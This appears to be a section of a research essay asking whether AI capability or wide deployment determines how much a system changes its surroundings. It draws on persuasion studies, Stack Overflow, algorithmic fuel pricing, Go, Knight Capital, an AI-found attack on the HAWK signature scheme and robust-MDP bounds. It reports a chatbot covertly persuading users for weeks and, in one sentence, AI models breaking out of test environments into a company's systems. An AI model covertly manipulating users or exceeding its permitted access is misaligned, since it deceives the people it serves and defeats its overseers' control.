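In the first experiment of Chen, Kalla and Le, the models persuaded about 20 people per hundred on immigration, while a short campaign video persuaded 13.5. A year earlier, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Progress in capability could explain the difference, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, with 614 to 757 words in a typical conversation against 258 to 281.

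The amount of text matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set frontier models against 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. After most of the debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them, the models were 4.1 points ahead.

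The researchers next restricted the models to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words sent a minute and a half apart. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Their checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and across all groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more. The restricted models had the same knowledge and reasoning as before, so much of their earlier lead came from speed, which an operator can limit without changing the model.

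These experiments also bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a final test, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. The model clearly outperformed the fundraisers, but Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to earlier tests because the stakes were this small. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is also hardly against a person's own interests.

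#### Why the total depends on reach

The effect on a population is roughly the number of people reached times the average effect on each. By the figures in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would persuade 187 people if it spoke to 1,000, and Grok 4 would persuade 1,180 if it spoke to 10,000. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones.

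Survey experiments pay people to listen, so they leave out the cost of getting voters' attention. Chen and colleagues tried to include that cost in 2025. They estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 using conventional methods. But they also found that conventional campaigning was much easier to expand, since few voters seek out political arguments with a chatbot.

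*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 participants used a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

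The effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a tenfold difference and far larger than any gap between current models in the surveys. The two treatments differed in style as well as in how often the subject arose, so exposure may not explain the whole difference. Still, Kalla reasonably concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. In the terms used here, the chatbot is less tightly integrated with its users in daily life than in a survey.

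The effect also fades with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So anyone who wanted to keep a population's opinions changed would have to keep reaching the same people.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is some evidence that capability without wide deployment changes little, but covert persuasion is hard to observe, and a shift of one or two points in an election would be hard to attribute to any one cause. Small effects can also matter at scale. If a company used hidden persuasion on 100 million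 users and moved only 1 percent of them, it would change a million minds.

### Stack Overflow with and without ChatGPT

Programmers who got stuck used to post questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where anyone could read the answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many asked the chatbot instead. Their move to private questions is a footprint and a clear case of an endogenous shift, because it left fewer public answers for other programmers and for developers who train future language models on such sites.

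Activity on Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) instead compares the site with its Russian-language and Chinese counterparts. Programmers there had similar questions but much less access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in Russia or China. The paper also uses two mathematics forums as comparisons, because the first version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics.

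Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians used the chatbot too. The method assumes that all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is a strong assumption for Russia in 2022 and 2023, when the war in Ukraine led many programmers to emigrate.

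The comparison with Russia and China supports the deployment claim, because access to ChatGPT differed while the model stayed the same. Mathematicians in the United States could open ChatGPT as easily as programmers could, but it was less useful to them, so the comparison with mathematics supports the capability claim. The fall was also larger for the most common programming languages, for which the model had seen the most examples. ChatGPT therefore needed both users and a certain level of skill to cause the 25 percent fall, but that figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

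The sudden fall came when OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free web page that anyone could use. OpenAI had finished training the series of models behind it early in 2022, and programmers could already pay to use related models. This timing suggests that wider availability contributed to the fall, but ChatGPT had also received extra training for conversation, which made it more useful.

The decline has since become much steeper. In December 2024 Stack Overflow received roughly three-quarters fewer new questions than in November 2022, and by the end of 2025 it received only a few thousand a month. Nobody can divide this later fall between access and capability in the same way, because language models could now also affect the sites once used for comparison. Chinese programmers have strong models of their own, and newer models are good at mathematics. Coding assistants also now work inside the programs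 in which people write software.

### Petrol stations with the same software

Simulated sellers can learn to keep prices high without being told to. Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Automatic pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its wholesale cost.

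No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. They looked for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often, change them by different amounts, or react faster to a rival, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts happened close together. A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, so they predicted adoption from decisions at each brand's headquarters, which depend much less on conditions in any one town.

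Adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, the effect depended on whether one or both had adopted it.

| Stations with the software | Change in the local market's margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | none detectable |
| Both | up 28 percent |

For a station earning 8 cents on a litre, a 28 percent rise in margin would be slightly more than 2 cents. The rise took about a year to appear after both stations had adopted the software. This delay fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, and an immediate improvement in pricing skill would hardly explain it. Margins did not rise at stations without rivals, though they should have if the software simply found more profitable prices than a human manager.

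The results strongly support the deployment claim, but they show that share should be measured locally. To affect a town with two petrol stations, the software had to be in use at both, but it did not need a large share of Germany's 14,000 or so stations. A regulator who looked only at national market share would miss the effect.

The software may still have needed some capability to raise prices. A program that could not learn, or that reacted to rivals only once a week, might never have done so. The study does not compare better software with worse because its data did not show which product each station used. Adopters and non-adopters might also differ in ways that the study's use of headquarters' decisions does not control for, for instance if a brand bought the software as part of a wider plan to raise prices.

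### How large orders move share prices

Financial markets provide the most precise measurements of how an effect grows with size. A fund that wants to buy many shares usually splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over hours or days. By the end, the whole order has on average moved the price by

I = Y · σ · √(Q/V).

Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number the whole market trades in a day, and σ is the price's typical daily movement. Y is a constant close to 1. Traders and physicists call this the *square-root law* of price impact.

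Suppose a share costs $50, typically moves by 2 percent a day and has a daily volume of 1 million shares, and let Y be 1. An order for 10,000 shares is 1 percent of the volume. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the order moves the price by a tenth of 2 percent, or 10 cents. An order for 40,000 shares, four times as large, moves the price only twice as much, or 20 cents. An order for 100 shares, a hundredth the size of the first, still moves the price a tenth as much, or 1 cent.

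Small participants are therefore less like perfect price-takers than the wheat farm, whose influence shrinks in proportion to its share. An order for 1 percent of the day's trading produces a tenth of the day's usual price movement, which is a reason not to treat a small deployment share as zero. However, the law describes averages over many orders, and a 1-cent movement from a single order would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations.

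Under the square-root law, impact is proportional to Q raised to the power 1/2, but for years researchers disagreed about whether this exponent was exact or varied from one market to another. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) examined eight years of trading in all the frequently traded shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, with data that let them follow every account. They found an exponent of 1/2, within statistical error, for individual shares and for individual traders.

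The individual traders surely differed in skill, but their skill apparently did not alter how impact grew with order size. It could still have altered the constant Y, which sets the impact of an order of a given size, and good traders may choose better moments to trade. In Kyle's model, by comparison, the price moves in direct proportion to the size of the order.

Knowledge does seem to affect how long a price change lasts. Gomes and Waelbroeck (2015) compared orders based on investment research with orders that funds placed only because clients had added or withdrawn money. Both kinds moved prices, but the change lasted after the informed orders and reversed fully within days after the others. Whether the change lasts depends on whether the trader was right, but the immediate effect depends mainly on the order's size, because other traders usually cannot tell the two kinds apart at first.

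This is good evidence that a kind of capability contributes to a footprint when size is equal. But it concerns information about a company's value, which would probably have reached the market eventually. Some of the change a skilled trader causes might therefore have happened later anyway, and that part is not an endogenous shift.

### Which designs vary capability

All five kinds of measurement deal with real people or real markets, but they compare different things.

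| Measurement | What differed | What stayed roughly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Arrangement of the page | The search engine and its users |
| Persuasion surveys | Model, training and instructions | One person, one conversation |
| Stack Overflow | Access to ChatGPT, or its skill at the subject | The model |
| Petrol stations | Number of local rivals with the software | The type of software |
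| Share orders | Size of the order relative to daily volume | The market |

Studies that compare different levels of deployment are fairly common, because ordinary business creates the differences. A company launches in one country before another, one petrol station buys a program and its neighbour doesn't, and funds place orders of different sizes. But only the experiments on search and persuasion assigned the differences at random. The other three studies relied on comparisons that other causes may have affected.

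Few studies vary capability while holding deployment constant. Companies tend to replace an old model with a better one for all their customers at once, and the better model then attracts more customers, so capability and deployment rise together. The main exception is research on persuasion, but those researchers measured the effect on one person at a time. They could not observe how newspapers, parties or voters would respond if a very persuasive model became common. Yet Trivedi and colleagues expect such institutions to adapt more sharply to more capable systems.

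None of the studies varied skill and share independently in the same live setting, so we do not know whether their effects multiply, as those of local control and share appear to in the search calculation. A navigation company could test this by choosing similar cities where the same fraction of drivers use its app, giving a better route planner to a random half of them, and tracking how far traffic drifts from the planner's forecasts in each city. It would have to change the planner for every user in the chosen half, since small trials can mislead.

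## Cases where capability and deployment come apart

Some systems have been highly skilled but narrowly deployed, and at least one was widely deployed despite having little skill. The table sorts four cases by how good the system was at its task and how widely it was deployed, a measure that combines share, permitted actions and integration. Go and chess programs appear twice because at first people knew the best ones only from published games, and later anyone could run similar programs at home.

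| | Narrow deployment | Wide deployment or direct access |
|---|---|---|
| **Very good at its task** | AlphaGo and AlphaZero, before free versions existed; an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures | Machine-learned weather forecasts; free Go and chess programs |
| **Bad at its task** | (no well-known case) | Knight Capital's share-trading program on 1 August 2012 |

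### Forecasts that leave the weather alone

Meteorologists have long predicted the weather by solving the equations of physics on large computers. Machine-learned models instead use patterns found in decades of past weather. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies national weather services across Europe, began regularly running one such model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 percent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which it uses for the forecasts in its search engine and on its phones. Google reported that the model beat its predecessor on 99.9 percent of combinations of weather variable and forecast period.

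Weather models can do only one thing, but they do it very well and reach an enormous number of people. The same amount of rain falls no matter how many people read the forecast. In the notation used for the route planner, P_π equals P for the atmosphere under every policy, so sensitivity is zero. Developers can therefore test a weather model on recorded weather and expect it to do about as well after release, which they cannot safely assume for a popular route planner.

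A weather-forecasting program does not change the weather, however accurate it is and even if a billion people read its forecasts, because the forecasts have no way to affect the clouds. So neither capability nor wide deployment is enough on its own for an agent to change its environment. If a government let the same program direct aircraft that seed clouds, it could affect the weather without forecasting any better.

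People respond to forecasts by leaving the coast before a hurricane or postponing the harvest, so how much a forecast changes its environment depends on what we count as the environment. Suppose 100 companies sell wind power a day ahead, and each typically misjudges its output by 100 megawatts. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical total error is √100 × 100 = 1,000 megawatts. If all 100 companies use the same forecast and make the same error, the total is 10,000 megawatts, and other power stations have to make up the difference at short notice. A model with half the error would reduce this to 5,000 megawatts, which is still five times the total when the errors are independent.

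In this example, wider use increases the disturbance, while better forecasting reduces it. The contrast is weaker in practice because forecasters have always shared much of their data and their errors were never independent. Better forecasting can also increase the effect on people, since residents who have seen forecasts come true are more likely to obey the next evacuation warning.

### How Go and chess programs changed human play

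In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives its rating as 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength, on which no human has exceeded 3,900. By the standard formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

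The rules of Go stayed the same when superhuman programs arrived, and a move has the same consequences whoever plays it, but human players changed how they trained and what they played. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals, describes how players switched from studying top players' tournament games to learning from AI programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had recorded before.

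The timing of improvement in professional Go suggests that players got better once they could use a strong program themselves, rather than when they could only study its games. AlphaGo's games against Lee had been available since 2016. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves stayed roughly level until a free program of this new type appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years.

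Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers had presumably heard about AlphaGo's famous moves, so the published games seem to have been a poor substitute for a program that could analyze a player's own games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* similarly reports that human moves came to resemble a program's much more closely from 2017, when such a program became public.

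Access alone was not enough either. To help a player improve, a program apparently also had to be stronger than that player. Chess computers went on sale in 1977, but the early ones played too weakly to teach the best players anything. They did help ordinary players. West Germans, who could buy them in the 1980s, improved more over that period than Soviet players, who could not.

#### How large the change was

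Beheim's own results suggest a modest effect. He compared the first two moves of 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024. The difference in openings from one year to the next jumped in 2018 but soon fell back to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 1930s had tried many radically new ones.

Because this measure compares each year with the one before, its fall means that openings stopped changing so quickly, and players may well have kept the new ones. Looking only at the first two moves also misses any novelty later in the game, which may be why the study of 5.8 million moves found a larger change. Still, Beheim suggests that the effect on openings was small because programs that had learned without any human games favoured many of the openings that humans had already settled on. Even a far more capable agent will change people's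 behaviour little where they already do roughly what it would do.

Chess offers a better test of whether a few published games can influence players. Google DeepMind released only 10 chess games by its program AlphaZero in December 2017, and another 200 a year later. The world champion, Magnus Carlsen, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". But Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions from leading players' games between 1985 and 2021 and found that programs like AlphaZero had not significantly affected the best players.

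The measurements covered move quality and excluded the first ten moves of every game, so they could have missed a change in style or openings. Chess players also had less to learn from AlphaZero than Go players had from AlphaGo, because top chess players had trained with programs that could beat them since the mid-2000s, while Go professionals first faced a superior program in 2016.

A few examples can teach more when they are chosen for teaching. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players lacked, then showed four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving positions of the same kind. The study was small, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero without ever playing against it.

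#### Whether these programs refute the capability claim

If the environment is the board, AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the strong claim that a capable agent always changes its environment. Its model of the world consists of the rules of Go, which have not changed since it began training. Human play has changed, but that does not make the model wrong, because the program never relied on a model of human players. A program trained in 2015 to predict professionals' moves would have fared worse, because professionals went on to learn from other programs.

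A defender of the strong claim could answer that they did not mean skill at one game. That restriction is reasonable, but they then have to say how general an agent must be before its environment has to change. A better answer is that the board is not a fair test, because no agent, however capable, can alter the rules by playing. Trivedi and colleagues confine their argument to settings where others push back, which excludes the board.

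Human players could learn from a game-playing program only once it played better than they did, so capability contributed to its effect on them. But most of the measured improvement in their play came only after free copies of such programs became available. These games are therefore consistent with a weaker claim, that capability increases an agent's influence provided that people have access to what the agent has learned.

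### A broken program with direct market access

Knight Capital was a large American broker. Its order router, a program called SMARS, took customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges, usually in smaller pieces. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

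The fault came from mundane mistakes. In late July a technician forgot to copy new software to one of the eight servers running Knight's router. That server still held code for a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function was meant to keep sending small orders until it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 programmers moved the part that counted completed trades, and nobody checked whether the function still worked without it. The new software reused the switch that had once turned the function on. When customers' orders arrived with the switch set, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges because it never registered that the customers' orders had already been filled.

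| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that set off the fault | 212 |
| Resulting trades | more than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | more than 397 million |
| Unwanted holdings | about $3.5 billion bought and $3.15 billion sold short |
| Knight's loss | more than $460 million |

That is roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and the price moved by more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The SEC found that Knight's trades contributed to these movements, and that some investors got worse prices as a result while others got better ones.

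The router had no forecast and no strategy, and it performed its own task disastrously. Yet it affected the market far more than an ordinary order, which moves a price only slightly. It didn't need a large share of the whole market to do this, since it normally handled only about 1 percent or slightly more of US share trading. Its share rose above half in certain stocks because nothing limited the number of orders it could send. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

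The program therefore did not need to be capable to have a large effect. But the case does not show that access alone is enough, because Knight's other seven servers had the same connection to the same exchanges that morning and processed their orders correctly. The eighth server differed in its policy. A better program on that server would have had a smaller effect, because it would have stopped once it had filled the customers' orders.

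Knight's staff could also have reduced the effect. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the disabled function, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed these messages as alarms. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement of a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

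### One discovery and the withdrawal of HAWK

The attack on HAWK is the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with the deployment claim. A digital signature lets a recipient check that a message comes from its stated sender. An international team designed HAWK to produce signatures that even a future quantum computer could not forge. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards, listed HAWK among nine remaining candidates (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Nobody was yet using it to protect real messages.

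HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with many dimensions. The scheme disguises a highly orderly grid, and an attacker has to work out how the disguised grid corresponds to the original. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of extra symmetry would make this much easier, but they had not found one in HAWK's grid.

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a cryptographic weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher ran several copies of the model together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave organisational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as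 infeasible, but another worked out how to exploit it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

For a small practice version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected effort of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which is 67 million times less. The full-size versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as the designers had intended. Longer keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Anthropic shared the attack with the designers in June and published it on 28 July 2026. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day and said that the straightforward repairs would make it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026).

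#### Why a discovery spreads without the system

This deployment was tiny by the usual measures. One person used an unreleased model for less than three days of running time, in a field where thousands of people work. A driver must run the route planner again for each new trip, so the planner's influence grows with the number of trips it handles, but anyone can use the symmetry in HAWK's grid without running Claude. Anthropic released a program, containing no AI model, that recovers a key for the practice version in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on one large server.

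A discovery's effect depends on how many people learn of it and what they can do with it, even if the system that made it rarely runs. The Stone Age traveller's better bows would have spread in the same way. Limiting the model's users would not have slowed the news about HAWK.

The model was also permitted only to read papers, calculate and write to its operator, and people then shared the result with others. Agents may be able to do more than they are permitted to do, however, since some have acted outside their test environments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

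#### Publication and standing as leverage

Defenders of the deployment claim can reply that Claude's finding had an effect because it was published and because HAWK was a candidate in an official competition. NIST runs that competition so that experts will attack the candidates, and designers expect to withdraw if an attack succeeds. If Claude had found the same flaw in a scheme that nobody was considering, there would have been nothing to withdraw. Human researchers had already eliminated an earlier candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

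Anthropic's second result of the same day supports this reply. For a similar sum, the same model found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. No software had to change, because the real cipher scrambles its data in ten rounds rather than seven, and even the attack on the weakened form requires an impossibly large number of encrypted messages. The comparison is imperfect because the findings themselves differed. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on applied cryptography, calls them very different in quality.

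The reply shows that capability was not enough, but it makes deployment a much less restrictive condition than it first appeared. Google controls its results page, and a newcomer can't gain that control through capability alone, whereas almost anyone can publish an attack. Anthropic's fame probably drew attention to this one, but an unknown student with the same code could have shown the designers the same thing, because others can check that it forges a signature NIST's reference software accepts as genuine.

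Integration was high in the sense that a competent person read the model's output and acted on it, but in that sense nearly every useful system is highly integrated. The deployment claim could also be defended by counting each use of the discovery as part of the system's share. Developers would then have much less control over share than they do with an ordinary product, because they couldn't withdraw a mathematical result by switching off the model.

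How much credit Claude deserves for the outcome is a separate question. In retrospect, Van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A human reached similar results later that week. If that person would have succeeded anyway, Claude only brought the withdrawal forward slightly. But the search is easier for someone who knows there is something to find, and it is unclear whether this person knew.

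### Discoveries that changed plans without being published

The events of December 2026 are a harder test of the argument from publication. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which rest on different mathematics.

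On 2 December, before the joint statement, the government urged organisations to move to the newer standards at once. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that major technology companies, including Google, supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

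All this happened although the public could not use the models and had not seen the attacks. The weaknesses had always been in the mathematics, and people changed their behaviour because they learned about them. The effect was considerable, though much of it so far consists of plans. Part of it might have come later anyway, because governments already wanted to replace older cryptography before quantum computers could break it.

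Authority mattered far more here than it had for HAWK. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running it, but in December they had to trust two well-known companies and a government. Morgenstern's point about forecasters with authority also applies to secret discoveries. Few organisations would have changed their schedules if an unknown group had claimed to have broken widely used cryptography and refused to show how.

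The companies could also have told nobody about the weaknesses. Their models would have been just as capable, but everyone else's plans would have stayed the same, at least until another laboratory found the weaknesses. Capability gave these companies the means to change what governments and businesses did, but whether and how that happened depended on a decision by people. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that a capable system must change its surroundings.

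### What striking cases can establish

A single counterexample can refute the strong capability claim, so it doesn't matter that weather forecasting and Go are famous or were chosen to make a point. But how we find cases matters a great deal for claims about what usually happens.

We know about Knight Capital and HAWK because the consequences were dramatic. Brokers install new software constantly, and the SEC does not publish an order about every mistake. AI models also produce many findings that have no effect outside the field. Besides HAWK and AES, Anthropic's account lists stronger attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers and small improvements against three further algorithms, and it mentions no practical consequence for any of these. Only one of the seven results led to a withdrawal, so HAWK alone gives a different impression from the full list. The list is also a favourable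 selection, because it leaves out any algorithm on which the model made no progress.

Collections of anecdotes have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects stories about AI systems, including AlphaGo's effect on human players. Such stories are good evidence that something can happen and may suggest how. But readers can't use them to estimate how often a capable system changes its surroundings, because people are unlikely to tell stories about systems that changed nothing.

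A fairer sample would start from a list that researchers drew up before knowing the results. CryptanalysisBench, which academics and Anthropic released in July 2026, does this for capability. It sets AI models 191 tasks in breaking ciphers, so failures count as well as successes. The Hacker News reports that five models broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes, but only six to 12 of the full-strength ones. To study effects in the same way, researchers would choose a few hundred deployed systems in advance and record which of them changed how people or markets behaved.

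Such a list would also fill the empty cell of the table. Faulty programs with little access to anything must be very common, but hardly anyone writes about them because they rarely affect anyone outside the firm that runs them. The same goes for faulty programs with direct market access that a working limit stopped within a second. We know that an error like Knight's can move prices by more than 10 percent, but without these missing cases we do not know how often such errors do.

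## What follows for robustness guarantees

Developers usually have to say how well an agent will behave before they can know how much it will change its surroundings. The strongest statement they can make is a robustness guarantee, which covers every environment in an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the usual way to build such a set. Researchers estimate the transition probabilities from past records and include every environment whose probabilities lie close enough to the estimates. They then look for the policy π that solves

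max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) ),

where U is the uncertainty set and R(π, P) is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

The formula describes a game in which the developers choose a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst environment in U. Because the adversary moves second, the guarantee already covers an environment that changes in response to the agent, unless the change is so large that the new environment is outside U. In the basic version, though, the adversary chooses only once, while real people may keep changing their behaviour for months.

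When developers build the set from records, more data makes their estimates more precise, so they need a smaller set to cover estimation errors. A company with ten years of traffic data might draw a tiny set around past traffic patterns and leave almost no room for the changes its own program will cause.

### How large a share a guarantee can cover

Suppose a route planner for delivery vans earns 1 point at every junction that a van reaches on schedule, and nothing once the van has fallen behind. In the planner's model of the city, vans never fall behind. In a second city, a punctual van has a 2.5 percent chance of falling behind before each new junction. The *L1 distance* between the two cities is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.025 for staying on schedule plus 0.025 for falling behind, or 0.05. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the distributions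 within some L1 distance of an estimate as an example of an uncertainty set. If the developers choose such a set with a radius of 0.05 around the planner's model, the second city lies on its edge.

How far the planner itself moves the city depends on facts that nobody has measured, so the following formula is only an illustration. Suppose that deployment changes the transition probabilities by an L1 distance of at most

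k × s × d.

The term d is how far the policy departs from past behaviour. If drivers used to take the river road half the time and the planner sends them that way 70 percent of the time, d is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If a quarter of drivers follow the planner, the deployment share, s, is 0.25. If the rest drive as before, use of the river road rises from 50 to 55 percent, and s × d is 0.1. Integration, k, converts this change in overall behaviour into a change in how the environment responds. With k at 0.5, the transition probabilities move by up to 0.05.

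The guarantee therefore holds up to a share of 25 percent. If the planner takes the river road 90 percent of the time, d doubles to 0.8 and the limit falls to 12.5 percent. If k doubles as well, perhaps because self-driving vans follow every instruction, the limit falls to 6.25 percent. All three figures assume that the model was exactly right before deployment. If errors in the data could already account for 0.03 of the radius, only 0.02 remains for the planner's effects, and the first limit drops from 25 to 10 percent.

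Capability does not appear in the formula, and greater capability need not raise d. A better planner may follow the usual routes and only time its departures better. The Go programs that learned without human games favoured many openings that people already played. Knight Capital's faulty router had no skill, yet its trading was far from normal. Greater skill can also raise d when the best policy is one that nobody has tried.

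The product form is also an assumption. Copied discoveries, such as the attack on HAWK, break it because they spread however small the model's share is. In other systems, the change may not be proportional to the share. If it grew with the square root of the share, as stock price changes do with the size of an order, the planner's first limit would be 6.25 percent instead of 25. The formula also implies that an agent that copies past drivers perfectly has no effect. But *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) points out that pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently around an autonomous car, and they might do so even if it drove just like a person.

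### What the guarantee is worth outside the set

At a 50 percent share, with the original k and d, the city may move by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, which can put it 0.05 outside the set. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a van that never falls behind earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. In the worst city of the set, a van has a 2.5 percent chance of falling behind before each new junction and earns 8.16 points on average, which is what the developers guarantee. In the city that the planner helps to create, the chance may be 5 percent. The van then earns 6.90 points on average, so the guarantee is 1.27 points too high even though its proof is correct.

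For other environments, one can limit the damage without knowing the details. Let P be the environment in the set that lies closest to the real one, P′, and let e be the L1 distance between them, at most, for any state and action. The guarantee holds in P, so the real result can fall short of it by no more than the difference between the policy's values in P and P′. Call these values V and V′. If rewards are the same in both, then for any current state x,

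V(x) − V′(x) = γ Σ_y [P(y) − P′(y)] V(y) + γ Σ_y P′(y) [V(y) − V′(y)],

where the sums run over the possible next states y.

The first sum is the cost of a single step with the wrong probabilities. An L1 distance of e means that a probability of e/2 has moved from some states to others. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two states can differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most e/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is the cost of all later steps. It is an average of the gaps at the next states, so it cannot exceed Δ, the largest gap at any state. Together these give

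Δ ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)²).

At half the market, with γ at 0.9 and e at 0.05, the guarantee may overstate the planner's value by up to 2.25 points out of a possible 10.

Researchers call this result the *simulation lemma*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it exaggerates, because the proof lets the same probability go astray again at every step. They track how much the two environments still have in common after each step and obtain a limit of

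1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)),

or 1.84 points in this case. They also prove that no smaller limit holds for every pair of environments at that distance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their work that further progress must come from training simulators differently, since a sharper analysis of the gap has little left to offer.

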